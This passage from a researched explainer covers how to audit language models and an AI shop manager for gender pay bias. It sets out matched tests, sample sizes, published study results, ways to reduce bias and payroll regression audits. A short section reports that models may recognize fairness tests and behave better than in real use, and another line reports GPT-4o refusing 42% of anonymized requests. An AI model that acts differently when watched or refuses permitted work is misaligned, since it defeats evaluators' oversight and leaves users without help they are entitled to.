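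Applicants who get no offer have no wage to compare, and leaving them out can hide a pay gap if the model screens women more harshly than men. Gerszberg and colleagues avoided this by asking the model about hiring and pay separately. In the pay question, they told the model that it had already found a candidate it was excited to hire, so every version of every résumé got a pay figure.

### How many applications a test needs

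Researchers usually plan a test around two error rates. At a 5% significance level, the test will give a false alarm 5% of the time when the model has no gender gap. If the gap is as large as the researchers assumed, a test with 80% power will detect it 80% of the time and miss it the other 20%.

To reach 80% power at the 5% significance level, the gap has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical amount by which chance moves the estimate. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the power.

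Suppose the tester sends one set of applications as men's and a different set as women's, and offers vary with a standard deviation of $3. To detect a gap of $1, the number of independent offers needed for each gender is:

2 × 2.8² × $3² ÷ $1² ≈ 142

Matched pairs need fewer because both versions describe the same work history, so differences between strong and weak applicants cancel out. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of $1.50, the number of pairs needed to detect a gap of 50 cents is:

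2.8² × $1.50² ÷ $0.50² ≈ 71

| Gap to detect | Independent offers per gender | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 142 | 18 |
| $0.50 | 566 | 71 |
| $0.25 | 2,261 | 283 |

Detecting a gap half as large requires four times as many applications. The tester won't know the standard deviations in advance but can estimate them from a small trial run.

If 71 matched pairs showed an average difference in hourly pay of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 35 cents in women's favor to 35 cents in men's. That would be strong evidence against an average gap of $2 an hour, but it would not rule out one of 30 cents, which adds up to $600 over a year of full-time work.

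#### Why repeats do not replace résumés

Sending one good résumé 1,000 times under each name would measure the pay gap for that résumé very precisely, but would show little about the gap for other résumés.

The differences between offers vary because the model's answers change from one run to the next and because the size of the gap changes from one résumé to another. Repeats average out only the variation between runs. Suppose the standard deviation is 90 cents between runs and $1.20 between résumés, which combine to give the $1.50 in the example above.

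| Design | Pairs of requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 résumé, 1,000 repeats | 1,000 | $1.20 |
| 71 résumés, 1 run each | 71 | $0.18 |
| 71 résumés, 10 repeats each | 710 | $0.15 |
| 1,000 résumés, 1 run each | 1,000 | $0.05 |

An analyst who treated the 1,000 repeats as 1,000 separate applicants would report a standard error of about 3 cents for the first design, which is far too small. Using the same two names throughout causes a similar problem. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked that their result still held after allowing for similar responses to the same first name or from the same employer.

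### Replaying a past decision

Repeating a single application makes sense when the question is about a single past decision. A human manager cannot forget an applicant and judge her again under another name, but a language model starts each conversation with only the text its software supplies. If Andon Labs saved the text Luna received before setting a wage, the company can rerun that decision as often as it likes.

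An investigator should begin by replaying the decision unchanged, perhaps 100 times. If the original wage rarely comes up, either the first offer was a fluke or the saved inputs are incomplete. The investigator should then change only the name.

Suppose the model makes one of the women a low offer of $22 in 80 of 100 replays of her unchanged application, and in 50 of 100 replays under a man's name. At most 50 of the 80 low offers would also have been made to a man, so at least 30 of them, or about 38%, depended on the name. The replays give a minimum probability that her name lowered her offer, but they can't settle whether it did.

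It would also miss several things:

- **Memory.** A replay needs the notes that Luna consulted when it made the offer, which may not be everything it had stored, as its forgotten attendance policy shows.

- **The live interview.** A saved transcript is fixed. If Luna asked a woman fewer questions about her experience than it would have asked a man, putting a man's name on her transcript would not restore the missing questions.

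- **Earlier hires.** Luna may have set later wages with earlier ones in mind. Replaying only the last offer accepts the earlier decisions, including any that gender influenced.

- **Model updates.** A replay needs the original model, which Andon Labs has since replaced. Outsiders can use an old version of Claude only while Anthropic keeps it available. By contrast, Gerszberg and colleagues downloaded several of the models they tested, including Llama 2, and anyone who keeps those files can repeat the work.

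### Common faults and how they show

#### Names that signal more than gender

Gary sounds decades older than Madison, so in a test that used only those two names, a preference about age could look like one about gender. Names also suggest race and social class. If the gap changes a lot from one pair of names to the next, the model may be responding to one of these other traits.

Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names using Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black names in the records but did not sound distinctively Black to the people they asked. To check whether social class explained the callbacks, they compared callbacks for each name with the education of mothers who had given their children that name, and found little relationship.

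Another check is to signal gender with pronouns instead of names. Besides typical men's and women's names, Gerszberg and colleagues used neutral ones, such as Jordan and Casey, followed by pronouns. If names and pronouns produce similar gaps, gender is a more likely cause than anything else the names suggest. However, gender may affect a model's output more when a résumé states it so plainly.

#### Models that recognize a test

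A language model may detect that a request is a fairness test and behave more fairly than it would in actual hiring. Sometimes it writes in its reasoning that it is being tested. A less direct sign is a pay gap that appears in realistic settings but disappears when the model gets only a résumé and a question about pay. Realistic material and separate conversations reduce the risk but cannot eliminate it, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

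#### Wording and order

Small changes to a prompt can alter a model's answers. When Gerszberg and colleagues asked models to give a reason for each decision, the models became 15% to 40% less likely to hire overall, depending on the rest of the prompt and the type of gender cue. The gender gap can shift too, so a tester should choose several wordings in advance and report the gap for each. If the model compares several applicants at once, the tester should also vary their order, in case it favors whoever comes first.

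#### Reporting only the striking results

In their second study, Born and colleagues had models rank 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate, such as flexible hours and stock options. Even if a model treated men and women identically on all 25, testing each term at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 72% of the time, assuming the comparisons were independent. Someone who published only the false alarms would seem to have found bias.

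Born and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so with 25 comparisons each has to meet a threshold of 0.2%. A report that describes one job or one pair of names is suspect if it doesn't say how many others the researchers tried, because they may have chosen the one that showed a gap. Someone who wants to show that a model is fair can likewise publish only the comparisons that showed no gap.

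#### One question standing in for a whole manager

Many tests give a model a résumé and ask for a salary, but an AI manager does much more than set pay. When a café run by Andon Labs' software needed a barista, the lead agent posted the job, screened résumés, held phone interviews and made offers, according to Fortune. Suppose such a manager writes shorter interview notes about women and then bases pay on the notes. A test that supplies identical notes would show no gap, even though real women would get lower offers. A tester could detect this by running the entire hiring process and comparing the results with those from the salary question alone.

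### The objection that gender cannot change alone

Matched tests seem to follow a standard for discrimination cases that *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) quotes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl's central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this misunderstands race and sex. They are social categories, made up partly of expectations about how people live and what they deserve, so changing the category also changes the meaning of everything else about a person. In her example, a man and a woman apply for jobs with identical résumés and in identical skirts. They differ in more than sex, because a skirt means something different on a man.

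*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) applies the argument to a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but the gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. An analyst isolating the effect of sex would hold the choice of department fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that expectations about who studies math are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society. In their view, removing those expectations to isolate sex is like trying to measure the effect of being Catholic apart from Catholic beliefs.

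Two ordinary résumés that are identical except for the applicant's gender may not describe equivalent people. An employer might take a three-year gap as time spent raising children if the applicant is a woman, but as a sign of trouble if the applicant is a man.

Kohler-Hausmann still considers matched tests valuable evidence of discrimination. She thinks their value comes from a widely shared moral judgment that people with these credentials deserve the same treatment, not from isolating race or sex.

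#### The reply that the test changes a signal

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that a tester need only change a signal of race or sex, not the trait itself, and observe how the decision-maker responds. Weinberger borrows an imaginary society from Kohler-Hausmann in which Royals wear purple capes and everyone else steps off the sidewalk for them. If a commoner puts on a cape and people step aside for him, the experiment shows that they treat Royals differently, even though the cape does not make him a Royal or explain why Royals have privileges.

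A name on an application works like the cape, provided that it reliably signals gender. The tester controls the words the language model receives, so she does not have to settle what gender is or find the point at which the model "perceives" it. This is useful because many researchers define the effect of race as the effect of perceived race and treat that effect as disparate treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) point out that such studies could establish or discredit discrimination claims in court.

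Weinberger accepts that the objection succeeds in some cases. Suppose a company fires a man for being married to a man. We could compare him with a woman married to a man, whom the company would have kept, or with a woman married to a woman, whom it would have fired. No experiment can show which comparison is right, because that depends on what the law against sex discrimination should protect.

When an application mentions maternity leave or a women's soccer team, testers who change the name from Emily to Daniel must also decide whether to change those details to paternity leave and a men's team. The best course is to run both versions and report exactly what changed.

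Weinberger's reply justifies using a matched test to find out whether a woman's name changes Luna's offers. If the name makes no difference, the reply still doesn't justify calling Luna fair, because a matched test cannot detect gaps that come from differences in careers or pay requests.

### A test plan for the San Francisco shop

To check whether Luna rewards men and women equally for experience, a tester would create four versions of each application: a man and a woman with two years in retail, and a man and a woman with ten. Bertrand and Mullainathan varied names and résumé quality in the same way. Better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for white names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black names. The increase for Black names was small enough to be due to chance.

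Luna's average offers might look like this:

| | Two years in retail | Ten years in retail | Value of eight more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man's name | $22.00 | $24.00 | $2.00 |
| Woman's name | $22.00 | $23.00 | $1.00 |
| Gap in men's favor | $0.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |

With these invented results, Luna would be right that experience raises pay, but it would add only half as much to a woman's pay as to a man's. A test that used only inexperienced applicants would miss this difference.

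The plan needs more applications than a simple matched test because it compares two gaps. If each gap has a standard deviation of $1.50 and they vary independently, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about $2.12. Detecting a 50-cent difference takes about 142 applications. Running four versions of each application five times takes 2,840 requests.

A tester could carry out the plan as follows:

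1. Restore Luna's setup from the spring of 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the original job listing, instructions and notes. Replace its email and phone with simulated versions so that it cannot contact real people.

2. Adapt 142 real résumés from people who might apply to a small shop. Make every applicant about 30, Johnson's age, and fill the remaining years with work outside retail. Otherwise, the applicants with more experience would also be older, and the test could not tell the two apart.

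3. Assign names at random from a long list of men's and women's names that suggest similar ages and backgrounds. Repeat part of the test with neutral names and pronouns.

4. Give all four versions of an application the same interview transcript, apart from the name and the years in retail, and the same requested wage.

5. Record whether Luna makes an offer, for which job and at what wage. Then ask what it would pay the applicants it rejected, and analyze those answers separately. If men become store leads more often, report that as a result, and do not adjust for it.

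6. Run a smaller second stage in which Luna interviews simulated applicants itself, to find out whether it questions men and women differently.

The tester should also decide in advance how to read the average gap. Suppose the plan treats anything under 25 cents an hour, or $500 a year, as small. If the whole 95% confidence interval is above zero, Luna's offers favor men. If the whole interval lies within 25 cents of zero in either direction, any average gap is small. An interval from 5 to 20 cents meets both conditions. If the interval includes zero but extends beyond 25 cents, the test is inconclusive and needs more applications.

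If Andon Labs no longer has Luna's original instructions and notes, a tester could write substitutes and run the same plan. The results would show how Claude Sonnet 4.6 sets pay in a shop like Andon Market, which may differ from how Luna set it.

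## What matched tests of language models have found

Nobody has published a matched test of Luna. Researchers have run such tests on many language models in three roles: advising a candidate what pay to ask for, setting an employer's offer, and choosing whom to interview or hire. The gaps have mostly favored men in pay advice and offers, but have often favored women in interview and hiring choices. Some models have shown both patterns.

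### Advice on what to ask for

Born and colleagues sent language models 86,000 requests for negotiation advice. In their exploratory study, the user stated their gender and an age of 35 or 45, and wanted a job as a marketing manager, an IT manager or a management consultant. The models recommended higher salaries for men than for women in all six combinations of age and job, by $2,408 on average.

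In the second study, only a first name and matching pronouns signaled gender. All four models still gave men higher salary targets. The gap ranged from $1,594 a year for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in between. Each model answered 20,000 requests. The average gap was $5,820, or about $2,500 without Claude. The models also advised men to negotiate over a wider range. Claude's ranges spanned $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women.

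The models also ranked benefits differently by gender, placing ten of the 25 terms higher for women and 14 higher for men. Only wellness programs showed no reliable difference. The odds of a higher ranking for remote work or parental leave were about 2.3 times as great for women as for men. The models ranked stock options, relocation help and a salary increase higher for men. In the open-ended advice of the first study, 80% of mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 89% of mentions of client engagement were in advice to men. The pattern closely followed 500 American adults' ratings of how strongly they associated each term with a traditional breadwinner or caregiver.

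Born and colleagues argue that the models were applying a group average to an individual, since the prompts contained nothing about anyone's family or preferences. This is their reply to the objection that the models were only predicting what men and women tend to want. That objection also explains the benefits better than the salaries. Many women may value parental leave more than the average man does, but that is no reason for them to aim for less money in the same job, unless the model predicts that they will trade pay for leave.

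Before any employer sees an application, advice like this could reopen the gap between men's and women's pay requests that closed when Hired.com showed candidates the going rate.

Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, tested four older models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus. They asked each model what salary a user should request for a specialist job in Denver, varying the user's sex, ethnicity or migrant status and the job's field and seniority. They collected 30 answers for each combination. Of 400 comparisons between two kinds of user, 111 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold.

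In some of these jobs, the models advised women to ask for substantially less than men. But only 40 of the 400 comparisons were between men and women, and the total of 111 also counts differences by ethnicity and migrant status, so that total is not a measure of gender bias.

The same four models behaved differently on other tasks. When a user gave an answer to a multiple-choice question and asked whether it was correct, every significant difference came from the models accepting women's answers more often, even when the answers were wrong. Telling the models to answer the questions as a man or as a woman barely changed their accuracy. Someone who ran only one of these three tests could have reported a bias against women, a bias in their favor or no bias, depending on the test.

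#### Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the shop

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model with the largest gap in advice, also ran Andon Market when Luna hired its first staff. That is a good reason to test Luna, but it doesn't show whether gender affected Luna's offers. The users in Born and colleagues' study were professionals on annual salaries asking what pay to aim for, whereas Luna was an employer making hourly offers to shop workers. A model that sets lower targets for women might also offer them less, or it might offer everyone the rate in its job listing.

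### Offers an employer would make

Gerszberg and colleagues asked seven language models to act as employers and answer separate questions about qualifications, hiring and pay. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the results don't describe current systems.

Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they usually rated her as better qualified. Yet most offered her less pay, with a gap of under 3 cents for every dollar offered to a man. GPT-4 and Gemini did not offer women less on average.

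The largest gap was 11 cents, for consulting jobs, in an early model from the French company Mistral. That figure probably exaggerates the bias, because it is the largest result from more than 1,200 combinations of model, field, prompt and gender cue, and each field had only five résumés.

#### A newer test that separates names from descriptions

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, adapted 2,484 anonymous résumés and had five models estimate a salary for each. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral. Each model played both a regular recruiter without training in bias and a senior expert with training in fairness. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions of the résumés than for the female versions.

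The two versions differed in more than names and pronouns. To imitate how people often describe men and women, the researchers gave male versions phrases such as "technical lead" and female versions phrases such as "people manager". An employer might pay more for one of those roles regardless of the applicant's gender, so this comparison alone cannot show how much of the gap came from gender.

Keita and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 300 of the résumés and four of the models, swapping names and descriptions separately. When the descriptions were identical, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the regular recruiter's estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three models, while GPT-4o-mini showed no reliable difference. In the senior role, only Llama had a reliable gap, of 2.0%. The masculine descriptions raised the estimate in all eight cases, by 1.0% to 2.9%.

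Part of a pay gap could therefore come from the words that applicants and their referees use, and hiding names would not remove that part. The models' top suggestion was a managerial job 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for the male version, but some male versions already contained phrases such as "senior manager", which may have affected the suggestions.

#### How these gaps compare with the shop's

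Felix Johnson earned $2 an hour more than the two women at Andon Market, a difference of 9.1%. In Keita and colleagues' experiment, a man's name added 1.2% to 2.0%, which is 26 to 44 cents an hour on a $22 wage. If Luna had a bias of that size, gender would explain at most about a fifth of the $2 difference.

But neither study of offers included a Claude model, and the gap in Claude Sonnet 4.6's advice was more than six times the average for the other three models. Bias in Luna's offers could also have been absent, or much larger than the biases found in these tests.

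In both studies, the models were asked for a single figure. Keita and colleagues' simulation had no vacancy, budget or rival applicants, and the models interviewed nobody. An AI manager that bargains could create a gap after giving its first figure, for example by raising its offer more readily when a man asks for more, as some of the human recruiters described earlier did. No matched tests of AI agents that bargain with applicants over pay appear to have been published.

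### Choosing whom to interview or hire

In hiring tests, some models favored men and others favored women. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, gave 332,044 job ads from an Indian government website to six mid-sized models that anyone can download. For each ad, the model had to choose between two equally qualified applicants, "Mr. X" and "Ms. X", for an interview. The models chose the woman for anywhere from 1.4% of jobs (Ministral) to 87.3% (Google's Gemma).

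The researchers also compared the advertised pay in the jobs that went to women and to men. A model assigns a probability to each possible answer, so they could move the cutoff for choosing the woman until she got half of the interviews. Five of the six models then tended to choose women for lower-paid jobs:

- Granite and Llama 3.1: about 9% lower
- Qwen: about 13% lower
- Gemma: about 48% lower
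- Ministral: about 57% lower

Llama 3 did the reverse and chose women for jobs that paid about 16% more.

For Llama 3.1, the model the researchers studied most closely, the pay gap came from sorting women and men into different kinds of work. The model chose women for about half of the personal care jobs but under a third of the construction jobs. It also tended to recommend women for jobs with flexible hours and men for jobs with travel or night shifts. The difference in advertised pay disappeared when the researchers compared similar jobs in the same occupation and state.

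#### Tests in which women did better

Several other tests have found that models favor women. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) had 22 models choose between matched résumés for 70 professions, and nearly all the models chose the woman more often. An and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, and it gave women higher scores. Karvonen and Marks describe the race and gender gaps in that study as mild, at 1% to 2%.

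Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps, but only in realistic settings. With a simple prompt and a warning against discrimination, the models treated men and women almost equally. When the prompt described a real company such as Meta or included an instruction to be highly selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%, consistently favoring women over men and Black candidates over white ones. Gender gaps were generally smaller than racial gaps.

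To test whether the company's own language about diversity had caused the gaps, the researchers deleted every such phrase from the description of Meta, and the gaps remained about as large.

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four other models on hiring in Japan. The models scored 60 Japanese-style résumés from 1 to 10, seeing each résumé under 12 men's names and 12 women's names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. The difference was reliable for Claude and three other models but not for Llama 3.3 70B. It was similar for finance managers, doctors, nurses and secretaries, so the models were not simply matching women to traditionally female jobs.

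Claude Sonnet 4.6 set lower salary targets for women in one study and gave them higher hiring scores in another. Someone could cite the first result to argue that Luna discriminated against women, or the second to argue that it didn't, but neither study tested hourly offers.

Three models appear in both studies. In each study, Claude had the largest gap of the three, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash and then Llama 3.3 70B. Some models may react more to gender than others, with the direction of the gap depending on the task. But the rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six.

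| Task | Test | Models | Gender cue | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Born and colleagues, second study | GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B | Names and pronouns | 80,000 requests | Targets $1,594 to $15,915 higher for men |
| Advice | Sorokovikova and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen 2.5 Plus | Stated sex | 30 answers per type of user and job | Lower targets for women in some jobs |
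| Offers | Gerszberg and colleagues | Seven models from 2023 and 2024 | Names, or pronouns | 120 résumés | Under 3 cents per dollar less for women; GPT-4 and Gemini were exceptions |
| Offers | Keita and colleagues, second experiment | GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral | Name, title and pronouns | 300 résumés | 1.2% to 2.0% more for men in four of eight cases, no reliable gap in the rest |
| Hiring | Gerszberg and colleagues | Seven models from 2023 and 2024 | Names, or pronouns | 120 résumés | About 14% more likely to hire women |
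| Hiring | Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Six mid-sized open models | "Mr." or "Ms." | 332,044 job ads | Women chosen for 1.4% to 87.3% of jobs; five models steered them to lower-paid ones |
| Hiring | Rozado | 22 models | Names | 70 professions | Nearly all favored women |
| Hiring | An and colleagues | A GPT model | Names | About 361,000 résumés | Slightly higher scores for women |
| Hiring | Karvonen and Marks | Commercial and open models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet | Mainly names | 111 résumés | Women favored in realistic settings; gaps of up to 12% for race or gender |
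| Hiring | Hoffstedde and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B | Names | 60 résumés, 12 pairs of names | Women 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale |

### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in the task given to the model. Gerszberg and colleagues found that the same models, given the same résumés, favored women in hiring but offered them lower pay.

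The reason for this is uncertain. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite a suggestion that developers overcorrected hiring decisions when training models not to discriminate. That training may not have corrected salary figures, which may still reflect women's lower wages in the training data. Both explanations are plausible, but these tests cannot confirm either, because the researchers observed only the models' answers, not how training shaped them.

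#### Order and missing information

In Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's study, the order of "Mr." and "Ms." in the prompt sometimes mattered more than anything else. When the researchers reversed the order, Ministral went from choosing women for 1.4% of jobs to choosing them for 99.9%. Averaged over both orders, it chose women about half the time, so its apparent preference for men was mostly an effect of the order. Llama 3.1 chose women for 41% of jobs in either order.

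*Fragile Preferences*, a 2025 study of order effects, warns that decisions based on rankings are especially prone to them. Tests that score one applicant at a time avoid the problem.

Mr. X and Ms. X also had no résumés. The models had only a job ad and the titles "Mr." and "Ms." to go on, which probably left more room for stereotypes about who does which job. In the tests that favored women, the models read a full work history. The choice of models may also matter. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used small open models, while most of the other recent hiring tests included large commercial ones.

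#### Wording and general instability

Changes to the prompt can create or remove a gap. Karvonen and Marks found that the racial gap that appeared with Meta's description went away when commercial models wrote out their reasoning first. It came back when the researchers also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. When Keita and colleagues told models to base a salary on the name alone, though the prompt still included the full résumé, the gap in men's favor grew in eight of ten combinations of model and role.

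Some differences may have little to do with gender. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* found that models that search for résumés can react as strongly to changes unrelated to demographics as to changes of race or gender. In Keita and colleagues' study, switching from the regular recruiter to the senior expert changed the average salary by 3.6% to 9.4% in four of the five models, more than the gender gap.

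A tester can check for random instability by making a trivial edit, such as replacing one common man's name with another, and measuring how much the offers change. If they change as much as they do when a woman's name replaces a man's, a single pay gap is weak evidence of gender bias. But random instability cannot explain a gap that favors the same gender across hundreds of résumés.

### Attempts to reduce the gap

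#### Instructions to be fair

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be fair, but this has worked poorly. Gerszberg and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt telling models to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion and to evaluate everyone without bias. It helped more with pay than with hiring, but not consistently, and the 11-cent gap in consulting appeared when the prompt included it.

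When Hoffstedde and colleagues told their models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely, women's advantage fell from 0.16 points to 0.14, a change small enough to be chance. Karvonen and Marks tried four different warnings against discrimination and still found sizable gaps in realistic settings.

Giving the model a fairer character did not reliably reduce the gender gap either. In Keita and colleagues' study, the model had a smaller gap as a senior expert with fairness training than as a regular recruiter in seven of 15 comparisons, a larger one in two, and no reliable change in six. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi gave Llama 3.1 various personalities. It chose women for 11% of jobs when told to be disagreeable and for 95% when told to be open to new experiences. An employer could therefore accidentally change how often a model chooses women by giving it an instruction about tone.

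#### Hiding the name

Removing names worked much better in the Japanese test, where women's advantage almost vanished because the name was the only difference between the two versions. Real applications contain other clues. When Karvonen and Marks removed names but added a college affiliation, the models favored candidates from historically Black colleges. A women's college or a women's soccer team could reveal gender in the same way, and an AI manager that interviews people by phone will usually hear a clue within seconds.

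When a privacy filter replaced the name with a placeholder, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests.

#### Changing the model's internal workings

Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing what happens inside the model. As a language model reads a text, it turns the words into long lists of numbers, called activations, and calculates its answer from them. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about men and for texts about women. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction along which the model represents gender. For every new text, they then moved the activations to the midpoint along that direction:

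new activations = old activations − (position − midpoint) × direction

Suppose texts about men average 5 on this scale and texts about women average 1, so the midpoint is 3. If a man's résumé scores 4.6 and a woman's scores 1.2, the edit moves both to 3 and changes nothing else about them. The model can no longer use that direction in later calculations to tell the two apart. The researchers did the same for race, at every layer of the model.

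In four open models, this cut gaps from as much as 11% to below 2.5% in every setting, and usually to below 1%. It also worked when a college was the only clue to race, even though the researchers had found the direction using other clues. The models became slightly less capable, with scores on a standard test of general knowledge falling by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

The method requires access to the model's internal numbers. Anthropic could apply it to Claude, but a customer such as Andon Labs could not. The experiment also tested interview decisions, not pay.

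### Whether the gaps reach real pay

None of these studies followed anyone's actual pay. Born and colleagues did not observe whether people took the models' advice. Gerszberg and colleagues, like Keita and colleagues, collected salary figures that no employer paid. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used advertised wages, which only 36% of the ads included, and no one was hired.

A gap in the salaries a model advises people to request could carry over into the salaries they are offered. On Hired.com, firms' offers rose about 91% as much as candidates' requests did. If every job seeker asked for exactly what the model suggested, and employers responded as those firms did, the average gap of $5,820 in salary targets would become a gap of roughly $5,300 in offers. In practice, some people will ignore the advice or already know the going rate, and employers with fixed pay scales will not respond to requests.

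Researchers could measure the real effect of a model's advice by randomly assigning women who are looking for work to get either the advice it gives women or the advice it gives men, then recording the salaries they accept. To learn whether AI managers pay women less in practice, they would need employers' payroll records.

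## Auditing an employer's whole payroll

A payroll audit covers the wages an employer has paid, so it can detect gaps that come from pay requests, job titles or raises, which a matched test holds fixed or leaves out. Auditors have used the same methods on human pay decisions for decades. Nobody appears to have published an audit of wages set by AI managers, so the real audits described here come from universities, where people set the salaries.

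### The steps

1. Define the workforce and the period. For an AI manager, include everyone whose pay it set under the same model and instructions, even people who have since left.

2. Group people who do comparable work, going by their duties rather than their titles.

3. Compute the raw pay gap for the whole workforce and for each group. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for American judges, recommends comparing hourly pay if workers chose their own hours, and annual pay if the employer may have discriminated in allotting them. If a shop pays everyone $22 but gives men 40 hours a week and women 30, the hourly gap is zero and the annual gap is 25%.

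4. Fit a regression to estimate the adjusted pay gap.

5. Look at the people whose pay is furthest from what the regression predicts. In a small group, a clerical error or one favored employee can create a gap.

6. Trace any gap to the decisions behind it, such as starting offers, job grades or raises. If the gap was already there on people's first day, raises did not cause it.

### What the regression estimates

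The usual equation is:

log pay = a + b × female + controls + error

"Female" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The controls are the other factors the auditor has measured, such as experience, each multiplied by the rate at which it raises pay. The error is whatever these factors don't explain. A computer chooses the values of *a*, *b* and the rates that best fit the payroll. Taking the logarithm of pay turns equal percentage differences into equal amounts, so the auditor can read *b* roughly as a percentage.

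The coefficient *b* is the average difference in log pay between women and men who are alike on all the controls, so it estimates the adjusted pay gap. If *b* is −0.05, women earn about 4.9% less than comparable men, or $22.83 when the man earns $24.

If the standard error is 0.02, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.089 to −0.011, so the data are compatible with women earning anywhere from 1.1% to 8.5% less. If the auditor could repeat the study many times, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The interval is needed even though a payroll includes every employee, because chance still affects who applied and what each person was offered. It allows only for chance, so the true gap may lie outside it if the auditor has left out an important factor.

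### When the whole gap lies between grades

Suppose a company employs 100 men and 100 women in two grades:

| Grade | Hourly pay | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | $40 | 60 | 40 |
| Junior | $25 | 40 | 60 |
| Average pay | | $34 | $31 |

The raw gap is $3 an hour, but adjusting for grade removes it because there is no gap within any grade. Whether that clears the pay-setting system depends on who assigned the grades. If a union contract had already fixed them by length of service, software that pays the standard rate for each grade has added nothing to the gap. If an AI manager assigned them, the auditor should test the grades too.

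In that case, the auditor should compare men and women who had the same qualifications when the manager graded them. If ten of the 60 junior women met the standard that the manager applied to men, it underpaid each of them by $15 an hour. Averaged over all 100 women, that is $1.50 an hour, or half of the gap.

In a report for a Canadian university's faculty association, Schirle found no evidence of a systemic pay gap after adjusting for the main influences on salary, but some evidence that women were less likely to become full professors.

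#### The Oaxaca-Blinder split

Economists often divide a pay gap in two using a method that Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published in 1973. As *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data* (2021) sets it out, the analyst first fits a pay regression to the men alone, to find how the employer rewards each factor in men. The analyst then applies those rates to each woman's own grade and experience, to predict what she would earn if the employer paid her as it pays men:

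gap = (men's average − women's predicted average) + (women's predicted average − women's actual average)

The first bracket is the part of the gap linked to measured differences, which economists call the explained part. The second is the remainder, or unexplained part. In the grade example, women average $31 and would also average $31 at men's rates, so the explained part is $3 and the remainder is zero.

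Now suppose the company pays senior women $39 instead of $40. Women's actual average falls to $30.60, and the gap grows to $3.40. Their predicted average is still $31, so $3 of the gap is explained and 40 cents is unexplained. An analyst who used women's rates as the standard would find $2.80 explained and 60 cents unexplained, so auditors should state which rates they used.

*Closing the U.S. gender wage gap requires understanding its heterogeneity* (2018) observes that people often treat the remainder as a measure of discrimination. The remainder can overstate discrimination because it includes the effect of any legitimate factor the analyst did not measure. *A new approach to the gender pay gap decomposition by economic activity* (2020) warns that the result may also depend heavily on which factors the analyst selects. The remainder can also understate discrimination, because bias may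 have shaped the measured factors. In the first version of the grade example, the remainder would be zero even if the manager had deliberately kept women out of senior jobs.

The explained part is also useful because an employer can change who holds which grade. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) describes conditions under which the explained part estimates how much the gap would shrink if the two groups had the same mix of grades. Here, promoting 20 junior women would close the whole $3.

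### An audit of 2,047 professors

The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign has used regression to study faculty salaries since the early 1990s. In the latest round, *Faculty Equity Regression Study*, Edwards and Lu (2026) analyzed the pay of 830 women and 1,217 men. They converted every salary to a full-time, nine-month equivalent and adjusted for rank, department, years since the highest degree and several other factors. They fitted one model to all ranks together and four to particular ranks or stages, and found no significant difference between men and women in any of the five models. If there were no underlying difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the one in the combined model 67% of the time.

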